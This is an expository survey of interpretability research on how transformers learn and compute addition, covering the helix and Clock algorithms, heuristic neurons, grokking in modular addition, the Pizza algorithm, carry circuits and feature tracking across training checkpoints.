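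Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. With period 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324° after removing full turns. The angles add up to 540°, or 180°, which is the position of every number ending in 5. A network that stores cosines and sines instead of angles can get there with the usual identities:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = (-0.81)(0.81) - (-0.59)(-0.59) \approx -1$$

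$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = (-0.59)(0.81) + (-0.81)(-0.59) = 0$$

The point (−1, 0) is at 180°. The other circles work the same way, and together they single out a number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the logit of each candidate $n$ is the sum of $\cos(2\pi(n-95)/T)$ over the four periods:

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
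| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

The fast circles easily exclude 94, but 85 is harder to exclude. This is consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found: 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers on their sums were off by a multiple of 10. All four periods divide 100, so the circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, and the model needs the linear part of the helix or some other information to do so.

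In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name taken from work on much smaller networks. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so it is still a hypothesis that the MLPs use trigonometric identities to do it. The helix for the sum also had a weaker causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

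### Neurons that follow simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models one neuron at a time, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the second half of the network were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. Many of these neurons had simple activation patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226−68=", it therefore slightly raised the logits of the right answer, 158, and nearby numbers. Other neurons responded to remainders, digit patterns or two equal numbers.

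Nikankin and colleagues call such a rule a heuristic. A direct heuristic responds to both numbers and promotes matching answers, while an indirect one responds to a single number and often passes information to later layers. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the overlap between the prompts that most activated the neuron and the prompts that satisfied the rule met a threshold of 0.6. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

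They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On sums that satisfied that type's rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and the drop was usually smaller on other sums. The remaining accuracy is what one would expect if several rules support each answer. Across 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct logit. Counting classified neurons at each checkpoint would therefore be a poor way to measure how well a model adds.

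In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama 3 models each use a shared core of neurons for sums written as symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a sum in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failed additions. This confirms that the neurons carry the answer. It is weaker evidence about why the other run failed, because the copied activity may contain the finished result. Still, a checkpoint that fails on one format may already have much of the circuit, so it is worth testing more than one format.

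### Carries in models that write single digits

All these models have single tokens for the numbers in question. Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, writes its answers digit by digit, starting from the left, so it needs to know about a carry before it has written the digits that cause it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how it adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model combines the sum of the current column with a continuous estimate of what is coming from the right, which they call the carry potential:

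$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right, before any carrying. For the tens digit of 36+59, the current column gives 3 + 5 = 8 and the carry potential is (6 + 9)/10 = 1.5. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the tens digit is 8 + 1 = 9.

If the model's estimate were slightly noisy, errors would cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, and they did. The best-fitting noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a potential of 0.95 would lead to a wrong carry about 16% of the time, while a potential of 1.5 would almost never cause an error.

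Wen and colleagues used probes on the final layer to test the column sum and the carry separately. The model got about 86% of the digits right. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave 96.0%, whereas combining the true column sum with the probe's carry gave 90.5%, so the carry is the weaker part. Pushing the final layer's activity along the line between two carry states also changed the digit, and cases near a boundary needed a smaller push. The team has not located the components that compute either quantity, so this account describes what the circuit produces better than how it works.

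This division of labour pairs a rough continuous quantity with an exact digit, as do the routes in Haiku's graph and the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL.

### Why a graph shows a table where other methods find a circle

These accounts conflict most clearly in the lookup features of the attribution graph. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix implies smooth circles, but the graph has separate features for combinations such as "ending in 6 plus ending in 9". In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape.

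Suppose, for example, that an MLP writes the last digit of a sum as a position on a circle. Two numbers, a cosine and a sine, can describe that position, but both are usually active. Training penalises a transcoder for active features, so it can get a lower penalty by using ten features, one for each digit, with only one active at a time. The feature for 5 writes the vector (−1, 0), the one for 6 writes (−0.81, −0.59), and so on. The reconstruction is perfect, but the graph contains ten separate labels and doesn't show that 5 is next to 6 and opposite 0. In this idealised case, a researcher could still recover the circle by comparing the vectors that the features write.

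The lookup stage may have a similar origin. Transcoder features need it because they can only add the contributions of the two numbers before applying a threshold. Neurons in Llama 3's gated MLPs do not have this restriction, because they multiply two separate projections of the residual stream. A transcoder trained on such a model could therefore need lookup features even if the MLP combined the numbers by multiplication.

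Lindsey and colleagues raise the same doubt about how models rhyme. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", but the researchers can't yet tell whether models work this way or the transcoder has split a single feature.

The periodic methods have the opposite weakness, because a lookup table would also produce spikes in a Fourier spectrum. The responses of ten separate last-digit detectors repeat every ten numbers, and any pattern of whole numbers that repeats this way is a sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. If the detectors were perfectly sharp, the spike at 10/3 would be as strong as the one at 10. Zhou and colleagues do not list 10/3 among the main components, which suggests something smoother than a table. The patching experiments are stronger evidence for the helix than the spectrum is.

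### One mechanism at several levels

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the accounts are compatible. It connects the circles to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers first searched the residual stream for a small set of directions along which swapping values between prompts would change the answer as predicted. They found such directions for the two inputs before the MLP in layer 18, and for the sum after it. Only 28 neurons in that MLP, about 0.2%, wrote strongly to the directions for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%.

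Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. For example, one is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another when two even numbers make an even sum. But the 28 neurons also fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the vectors within a group add up to one that points to the position of 22 on that circle.

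Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activity into an ordinary sum, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. They suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds in these tasks. The periods are consistent with this because they all divide 100.

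A circle in the model's representation doesn't prove that the model computes with it. The model arranges the twelve months in a circle at the token for the month, but no such circle was detectable at the last token in layer 18, where the addition takes place. For the number circles there is causal evidence, since moving the activity along them changed the answers. However, the researchers had to enlarge these circles to ten times their normal size, which suggests that other information also influences the answer.

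So it is reasonable to treat rules and circles as descriptions of one mechanism at different levels, and lookup features as a sparse description of it. The direct evidence for this comes from one layer of one model, and the choice of 28 neurons probably missed some with long periods. The rule and circle descriptions also still differ on how closely the neurons depend on each other. In a bag of heuristics, each rule could help as soon as it appears in training, whereas vectors that have to add up to the right angle might help little until most of them are in place. The two parity neurons suggest something in between, because removing them shifted probability towards neighbouring numbers without destroying the rough answer.

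### Signs to look for at a checkpoint

No single measurement covers all of this. The following signs can each be followed through training:

| Sign | What would count as presence | Account it tests | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | Spikes at periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in number vectors or logits | Fourier features, helix | Whether the model uses the waves, and whether smooth circles or separate detectors produce them |
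| Probe | A classifier reads the sum, a carry or a position on a circle at the last token | Layer-by-layer accounts, helix | Whether the model uses the information, and directions that rotate with context |
| Neuron classification | The prompts that activate a neuron most match a simple rule | Bag of heuristics | Rules that no one thought to list, the strength of each neuron's push, and patterns spread over several neurons |
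| Ablation effect | Accuracy falls after removal of the chosen neurons or helix directions, but not of random ones | Helix, bag of heuristics | Components with backups, and early parts of a circuit that do not yet affect accuracy |
| Graph path | Features for the two numbers lead through lookup features to the sum | Attribution graph | Circles that the transcoder has shattered, paths hidden in error nodes, and behaviour on other prompts |

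## Addition in small transformers trained from scratch

Researchers can follow most of these signs at once when a small model learns only addition. The fullest known account of a circuit forming comes from such a model, a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Most later explanations of how addition forms in small networks start from their paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

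In modular addition, the model reads two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and has to output $(a+b) \bmod 113$. For 70 and 80, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on about 3,830 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs (30%) and tested it on the rest. Each of the 40,000 training steps used all the training pairs. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, at the very strong setting of 1.

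The model soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Grokking happened with all five random seeds that Nanda and colleagues plotted.

### The algorithm and its five frequencies

The finished model adds by rotation, like the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for GPT-J. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding places the number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$ on a circle, as a cosine and a sine. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these values and combine the products, using the same trigonometric identities as in the circle calculation for 36 + 59, to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle $w_k(a+b)$. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$:

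$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The result is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other candidate. In principle, a single frequency is therefore enough. In practice, the gap is far too small. With $k = 14$, the wave repeats about every 113/14 ≈ 8.07 numbers, so candidates that are 8 apart get almost the same score. The model Nanda and colleagues examined uses five frequencies and adds up their waves. For 70 + 80, if all five waves had equal strength, some of the candidates would score as follows:

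| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 barely separates the right answer, 37, from 45, with a difference of only 0.0015, but frequencies 35 and 52 separate them clearly. When all five waves are added, the wrong answers with the highest totals are 21 and 53, each 16 away from 37, and their totals are 2.41 below that of 37. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable answer, the model would have to multiply the five waves by about 2, but it would have to multiply the frequency 14 wave alone by about 3,000. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay penalises.

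Nanda and colleagues have better evidence for this algorithm than Kantamneni and Tegmark have for its counterpart in GPT-J, where the combining step is still a hypothesis. In the small model, the MLP's activity contains the sine and cosine of the sum for all five frequencies, each accounting for more than 90% of the variation along its direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the model's loss (its prediction error). Deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

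### Two losses that reveal the hidden circuit

Knowing the finished algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much of it was already there. They split the logits at each checkpoint into waves and calculated two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the model's loss when only the waves for the sum at the five key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the logits. It falls as the general circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself.
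- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing and everything else remains. It is low if the model has memorised the answers, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies. It rises as the model comes to rely on the general circuit, even for pairs it had already memorised.

| Phase | Steps | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
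|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During memorisation, the model learns the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps, its ordinary losses hardly change, but the two new measures move in opposite directions, which shows that the model is replacing memorised answers with calculated ones. The sum of the squared weights also falls. During cleanup, weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution, and the model finally succeeds on unseen pairs. The flat training loss did not reveal these changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) have since proved for simple networks that features can improve while the training loss barely changes.

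Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the model ends up using, so Nanda and colleagues could calculate them only after training, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will come. The measures also can't show whether other frequencies grew for a while and then faded. In the finished model, a sixth frequency is strong in the embedding but plays little part in later layers, and restricted loss counts it as noise.

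### How gradual growth produces a late jump

*A Toy Model of Universality*, a 2023 follow-up, explains that the jump comes late because noise from the memorised solution interferes with the general algorithm on unseen pairs until the general algorithm is strong enough to compete.

Accuracy on unseen pairs can rise steeply as the general circuit strengthens relative to the memorised solution. Suppose that on an unseen pair the general circuit raises the right answer's logit by $G$, while the memorised solution adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to all 113 logits. The model is right only if the right answer's logit is higher than the other 112. With normally distributed noise, this happens about 8% of the time when $G = \sigma$, about half the time when $G = 2.5\sigma$, and about 91% of the time when $G = 4\sigma$. Starting from $G = \sigma$, doubling the general circuit's strength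 and halving the noise would therefore raise accuracy from about 8% to 91%.

The way accuracy is scored explains only part of the jump. During cleanup, the squared weights fall more sharply than before, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies much faster. Although the general circuit forms gradually, the network removes the memorised solution fairly quickly.

### Why the general circuit wins

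The leading explanation of the delay is circuit efficiency. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training with weight decay minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ for the strength of weight decay. Once the model gets every training pair right, it can still lower the first term by making its logits larger, but larger weights raise the second term. A circuit that produces the same logits with smaller weights is more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight to it from less efficient ones.

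Grokking requires the general circuit to be more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where training could adjust the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising. When both conditions held, the simulation showed the usual delay before generalisation. When they made the general table less efficient, the loss on unseen examples never fell. When the two tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

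The theory also predicts a critical dataset size at which memorising and general circuits are equally efficient, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional pair, while a general circuit can handle new pairs without more weight. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a dataset well below that size. It went back to memorising and lost its ability to handle unseen pairs, which they call ungrokking. Another network, trained near the critical size, improved after a delay but only reached 83% accuracy. Ungrokking is the more persuasive result because, if grokking were just a matter of searching long enough for a good solution, a network that had found one should keep it.

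The simulation assumes that the general circuit is slower to learn and doesn't explain why. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) instead tries to predict how long the delay lasts. If weight decay shrinks the squared size of the weights exponentially at rate $\gamma$, from $V_{\text{mem}}$ for the memorised solution to $V_{\text{post}}$ for the general one, this takes a time of roughly

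$$T \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

With modulus 97, the delay for modular multiplication was about 3.5 times the delay for addition (3,320 against 960), and the gap between the memorising and general solutions was correspondingly larger. On sparse parity, where the model must tell whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose together, with no delay. According to the theory, this should happen when the gap between the two solutions is small.

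*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found that the length of the delay also depends on the number of distinct training examples and the base in which the numbers are written. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the gap between the losses on training and unseen pairs disappears, although both losses still fall sharply at some point.

The role of weight decay is less clear than the efficiency theory suggests. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation, but networks with enough data can grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that, with slightly too little data, grokking sometimes begins without weight decay and then stops. This happens because, when a model becomes extremely confident, the computer rounds its error on many training examples to exactly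 zero, and those examples no longer change the weights. Some failures without weight decay therefore come from limited numerical precision rather than a lack of pressure towards the general solution.

### How neurons settle on one frequency

Efficiency explains why a general circuit would replace a memorising one, but not where the general circuit's frequencies come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains their origin in networks without attention. Its main example is a network with 512 neurons and the modulus 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, but by the end of training only one remains in each neuron.

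Which frequency wins in a given neuron depends on each frequency's initial strength and on how well the neuron's input and output weights are aligned at that frequency. If the input wave has phase $\phi$ and the output wave has phase $\psi$, they are perfectly aligned when $\psi = 2\phi$. The cosine of $2\phi - \psi$ controls how fast the frequency grows, and the sine controls how fast the phases turn towards alignment. Growth speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, so a small initial advantage becomes a large one. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They proved it for small starting weights and neurons that square their input, but their experiments used ReLU neurons, which set negative inputs to zero.

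The same analysis bears on a question about language models: whether the parts of an addition circuit are useful before the rest are in place. For an aligned neuron, the contribution to the logit of candidate $c$ is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\phi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\phi)\Big]$$

Only the first term in the brackets favors the right answer. The other two can together reach three times its size, so a single neuron is unreliable. But these two terms depend on the neuron's phase $\phi$, and they cancel out across many neurons whose phases are evenly spread. In the theory, the random starting weights already spread the phases and each neuron develops independently at first, so the cancellation does not require the neurons to appear together in one sudden step.

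Some noise remains even when the phases are perfectly spread and every frequency is present. The network raises the score of $a+b$ the most, but it also raises the scores of $2a$ and $2b$ by half that amount. For 70 + 80 with modulus 113, these false peaks are at 27 and 47.

He and colleagues also divide grokking into different stages than Nanda and colleagues do. They trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2, and the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply while the weights were still growing. Weight decay became the dominant force only after about 10,000 steps. In Nanda and colleagues' model, the squared weights were already falling while the circuit formed. So a drop in weight size does not reliably mark circuit formation in every network.

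They also found that, after memorisation, their network was right on unseen pairs whose mirror image was in the training data, such as 80 + 70 when it had seen 70 + 80, but failed on all the others. The usual way of testing, which divides the pairs at random, can make this look like the start of generalisation.

These explanations all start by describing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes part of what needs explaining, since waves can solve modular addition without training having to find them. The paper tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data, using the largest terms in the weight updates.

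### The Clock and the Pizza

The same task can also lead to a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention weights, so it could not use them to multiply information about the two numbers. It learned a method that the paper calls the Pizza algorithm.

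Both models place the numbers on circles. The Pizza model then takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The line from the centre of the circle through the average of the two numbers' positions identifies their sum. The network can extract the sum with an operation close to an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily. This method works less well when the numbers are far apart on the circle, because their average is then closer to the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

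The two algorithms therefore give different logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues tested these formulas by keeping one circle at a time in the constant-attention model. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The model's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When the researchers varied the model's width and attention strength, networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Some networks used several imperfect Pizza algorithms in parallel, and others used no circles at all.

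This affects progress measures such as restricted loss, which keeps only waves that depend on $a+b$. In a Pizza network, restricted loss would average out the factor that depends on $a-b$, leaving what would look like a weaker Clock. The measure could show that a circuit with the right frequencies was forming, but not which algorithm it used. The formula from He and colleagues contains the same factor, squared, because their networks also add the two inputs before applying a nonlinear function. Their theory therefore describes something closer to the Pizza.

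Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference is smaller than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds that both kinds of network approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that several remainders together can identify a number. In addition modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 responds to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so it gives roughly the remainder after division by 4. Groups of neurons with other frequencies give other approximate remainders, and only the right answer fits them all. *On the geometry and topology of representations* shows that the Pizza's discs are a projection of the same torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) that two full circles would form. It concludes that these networks tend to arrive at the same arrangement of logits.

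Both views can be right, because the networks agree at the level of remainders but differ in how the MLP combines the two inputs. Researchers who claim that "the same circuit" formed in two training runs have to state which level they mean.

### Digits and carries

Modular addition has no carrying. In ordinary addition with one token per digit, a model has to learn to add each column and to pass carries to the next column, and researchers can measure these two skills separately.

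Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model on five-digit sums and divided the task into parts. They plotted the loss separately for sums that needed no carry at a given digit, sums that needed a simple carry, and sums where a carry had to pass through a 9. The last case occurs in 45 + 55. The units make 10 and send a carry to the tens, where 4 + 5 makes 9, which produces a carry only when one arrives from the right.

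The losses for plain digit addition and simple carries started at the same level and later dropped quickly, though the loss for plain addition dropped faster. The loss stayed noisy for sums where a carry passes through a column that adds up to 9. The model learned to handle one such column, as in 45 + 55, but not several in a row, as in 445 + 555. These cases are rare. With random digits, a given column adds up to 9 and the column to its right produces a carry in 4.5% of sums. The figure is 0.45% for two 9s in a row and 0.045% for three.

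In the finished model, plain digit addition depended on one attention head. Replacing that head's output with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez did not repeat this test during training, so their curves show when the model became good at each part of the task, but not when each head took on its role. They compare the three stages in the curves to memorisation, algorithm discovery and cleanup. The comparison is loose, since the model trained on 1.8 million of 10 billion possible sums and they did not measure whether a memorised solution was removed.

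Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a six-layer transformer to add four numbers of up to three digits. It learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, the opposite of the order taught in school. The order was the same when the model had to write its answer from right to left.

Their explanation is statistical. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the total is likely to be larger, so the model can improve its guess for the thousands digit by using a single input digit. A single input's units digit doesn't help predict the total's units digit, because the other three random digits make every result equally likely. Lower digits become easier to predict once the model has some information about carries. When adding two numbers, for example, if a column contains a 1 and produces a carry without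 receiving one, its other digit must be 9, so that column of the total is 0.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. The model then failed to learn the lower digits. Random labels could have disrupted training, so they also ran a version with correct answers in which errors on the thousands digit did not count. Error rates on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. This is good evidence that learning one digit prepares the model for the next. The order varies between models, though. In Quirke and Barez's model, the leading digit also came first, but the units digit quickly reached the lowest loss once the model began to learn it.

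### A sudden change in attention

Before a model can add digits, its attention heads have to bring them together, and they can learn to do this abruptly. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained models on three-digit sums with totals below 1,000. In one-layer models, the attention pattern suddenly changed into a staircase, with each digit position attending to the matching digit of the other number, and accuracy improved at the same time. The two heads could change at different times.

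Kruthoff calls this a non-grokking transition. The internal change and the improvement coincided here, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' model a circuit grew for thousands of steps before it became visible. The one-layer models never reached perfect accuracy, but two-layer models did. The staircase pattern appeared so early in the two-layer models' training that Kruthoff saw nothing notable in their learning curves. Depth can therefore affect how easily researchers notice a transition.

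In the two-layer models, the first layer adds the digits in each column, attention in the second layer determines where a carry is needed, and the last MLP adds the carry. When Kruthoff removed that MLP, the models still got 90 to 96% of the digits right in sums without carries. When a digit needed a carry, the models' output for that digit was usually exactly one too low.

### What stays the same across accurate models

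In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) later asked whether accurate models always end up with the same circuit. They trained 46 models with different seeds, depths and numbers of digits, including some that also learned subtraction. Most had two or three layers, and the researchers added extra examples of long carry chains to the data. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

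These models can handle long chains of carries because they represent each column as one of three states: a definite carry, definitely no carry, or undecided. A column is undecided when its digits add up to 9, because it then carries only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and the tens are both undecided. The units, 5 + 8 = 13, produce a definite carry, which makes the tens carry and then the hundreds, so the answer starts with 1. Because the model writes the answer from left to right, it has to work out these carries before writing the first digit.

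In all 27 accurate models that could add, Quirke and colleagues found components for the digit sums, the three-state carries and the settled carries, in an order that the algorithm allows. The models differed in which heads did which job, how many backups there were and how late they settled the carries. Since the search only accepted components that fitted the algorithm, finding them is not strong evidence on its own. A second test, on a five-digit model, is more convincing. When the researchers kept 48 of its 152 components and replaced the outputs of the others with averages, the model retained 94% of its original accuracy. When they kept 48 random components instead, it got nothing right.

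The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether they developed the same way during training. Its results suggest that the same roles will probably appear in a new training run, but probably not in the same heads and layers. Tracking one head across seeds could therefore miss a circuit that formed normally elsewhere.

These models also trained on new sums at every step and could not have memorised the answers to billions of possible questions. An accurate addition circuit can therefore form without the model first learning a memorised solution that later training has to remove.

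### When addition depends on another circuit

The numbers a language model has to add are often not next to each other, so it must first find them. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies this with problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", in which a two-layer transformer has to look up b and then add modulo 59.

The addition circuit was tested separately by bypassing the lookup and giving the last MLP the two correct numbers directly. In the finished model, this circuit alone solved 99.94% of all pairs. It became accurate within the first 5,000 training steps, as did the model's answers to sums without variables. Accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the attention heads learned to match variables with their values. It jumped again between steps 14,500 and 16,000 because of the variable b, which had never appeared in one of the two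 positions of the sum during training. Until then, the model's attention to b in that position was too weak. A second run showed the same two jumps at different steps, with a different variable lagging.

Someone who tested only sums with variables would conclude that addition appeared at about step 5,350, although the addition circuit was already working by then. The same problem may arise with language models, which can answer wrongly because they failed to find the numbers rather than because they failed to add them. The reason Exoo and colleagues offer for addition coming before variable lookup is that a working addition circuit provides a useful training signal for the lookup. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that once addition works, the first weight update on problems with one variable mainly strengthens the matching between variables and their values.

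In *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) studied another way of selecting the relevant numbers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add the first five of 12 tokens, modulo 2 or 3, and limited its vectors to two dimensions so that they could plot everything it did. Ideally, attention ignores the last seven tokens and the order of the first five, so that sequences with the same relevant tokens end up at the same point. A later version of this work, *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, uses the term "clustering heads" for the attention circuits that do this.

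The model first arranged the sequences into clusters and then learned which answer belonged to each. The loss sometimes spiked during training, and the researchers traced spikes to the normalisation layers, where a small change in a short vector can cause a large change in its direction. A spike in the loss therefore does not necessarily mean that a circuit is being reorganised.

### What may not carry over to language models

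Repetition is the most important difference. Nanda and colleagues' model was trained on the same 3,830 pairs 40,000 times, so it could easily memorise them, and weight decay then had a memorised solution to remove. A language model is trained on most of its text only a few times. But small sums such as 2 + 2 appear in many documents, so a language model could memorise those and still have to calculate 367 + 485. If so, the phases of grokking might apply to only some sums.

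Weight decay was also much stronger than usual. Nanda and colleagues set it to 1 and He and colleagues to 2, while Quirke and colleagues used 0.1 for their accurate models and Exoo and colleagues used 0.02. Under the efficiency theory, weaker decay should not change which solution the model ends up with, but Nanda and colleagues found that it makes grokking take much longer, so a language model's training might end before any cleanup took place.

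A model trained on only one task is easier to measure. Researchers can run every possible input and delete all but five frequencies from the output without damaging anything else the model does. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues linked to addition also work on months, weekdays and hours. Restricted loss has no direct equivalent there, because no one knows how to keep only addition in a model that uses the same parts for other purposes.

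The frequencies in small transformers probably also have a different origin from those in language models. With a prime modulus such as 113, no frequency is special, and in He and colleagues' theory the random starting weights determine which one each neuron learns. Language models repeatedly learn periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which fit the decimal system. Random starting weights would not produce the same periods in models from different developers, so the cause is more likely the training text or how the tokenizer splits numbers.

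## Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

In the small modular-addition network, researchers could follow five known frequencies through training. In a language model, they first have to find the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of features called a dictionary. Training a separate autoencoder on each of two checkpoints gives two dictionaries with unrelated numbering, so feature 812 in one need not correspond to feature 812 in the other.

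Matching features between dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint is unreliable, because dictionaries differ even when the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. At that rate, most features would seem to vanish between two identical checkpoints. The problem is milder for important features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds account for most of the reconstruction, while the others each have little effect.

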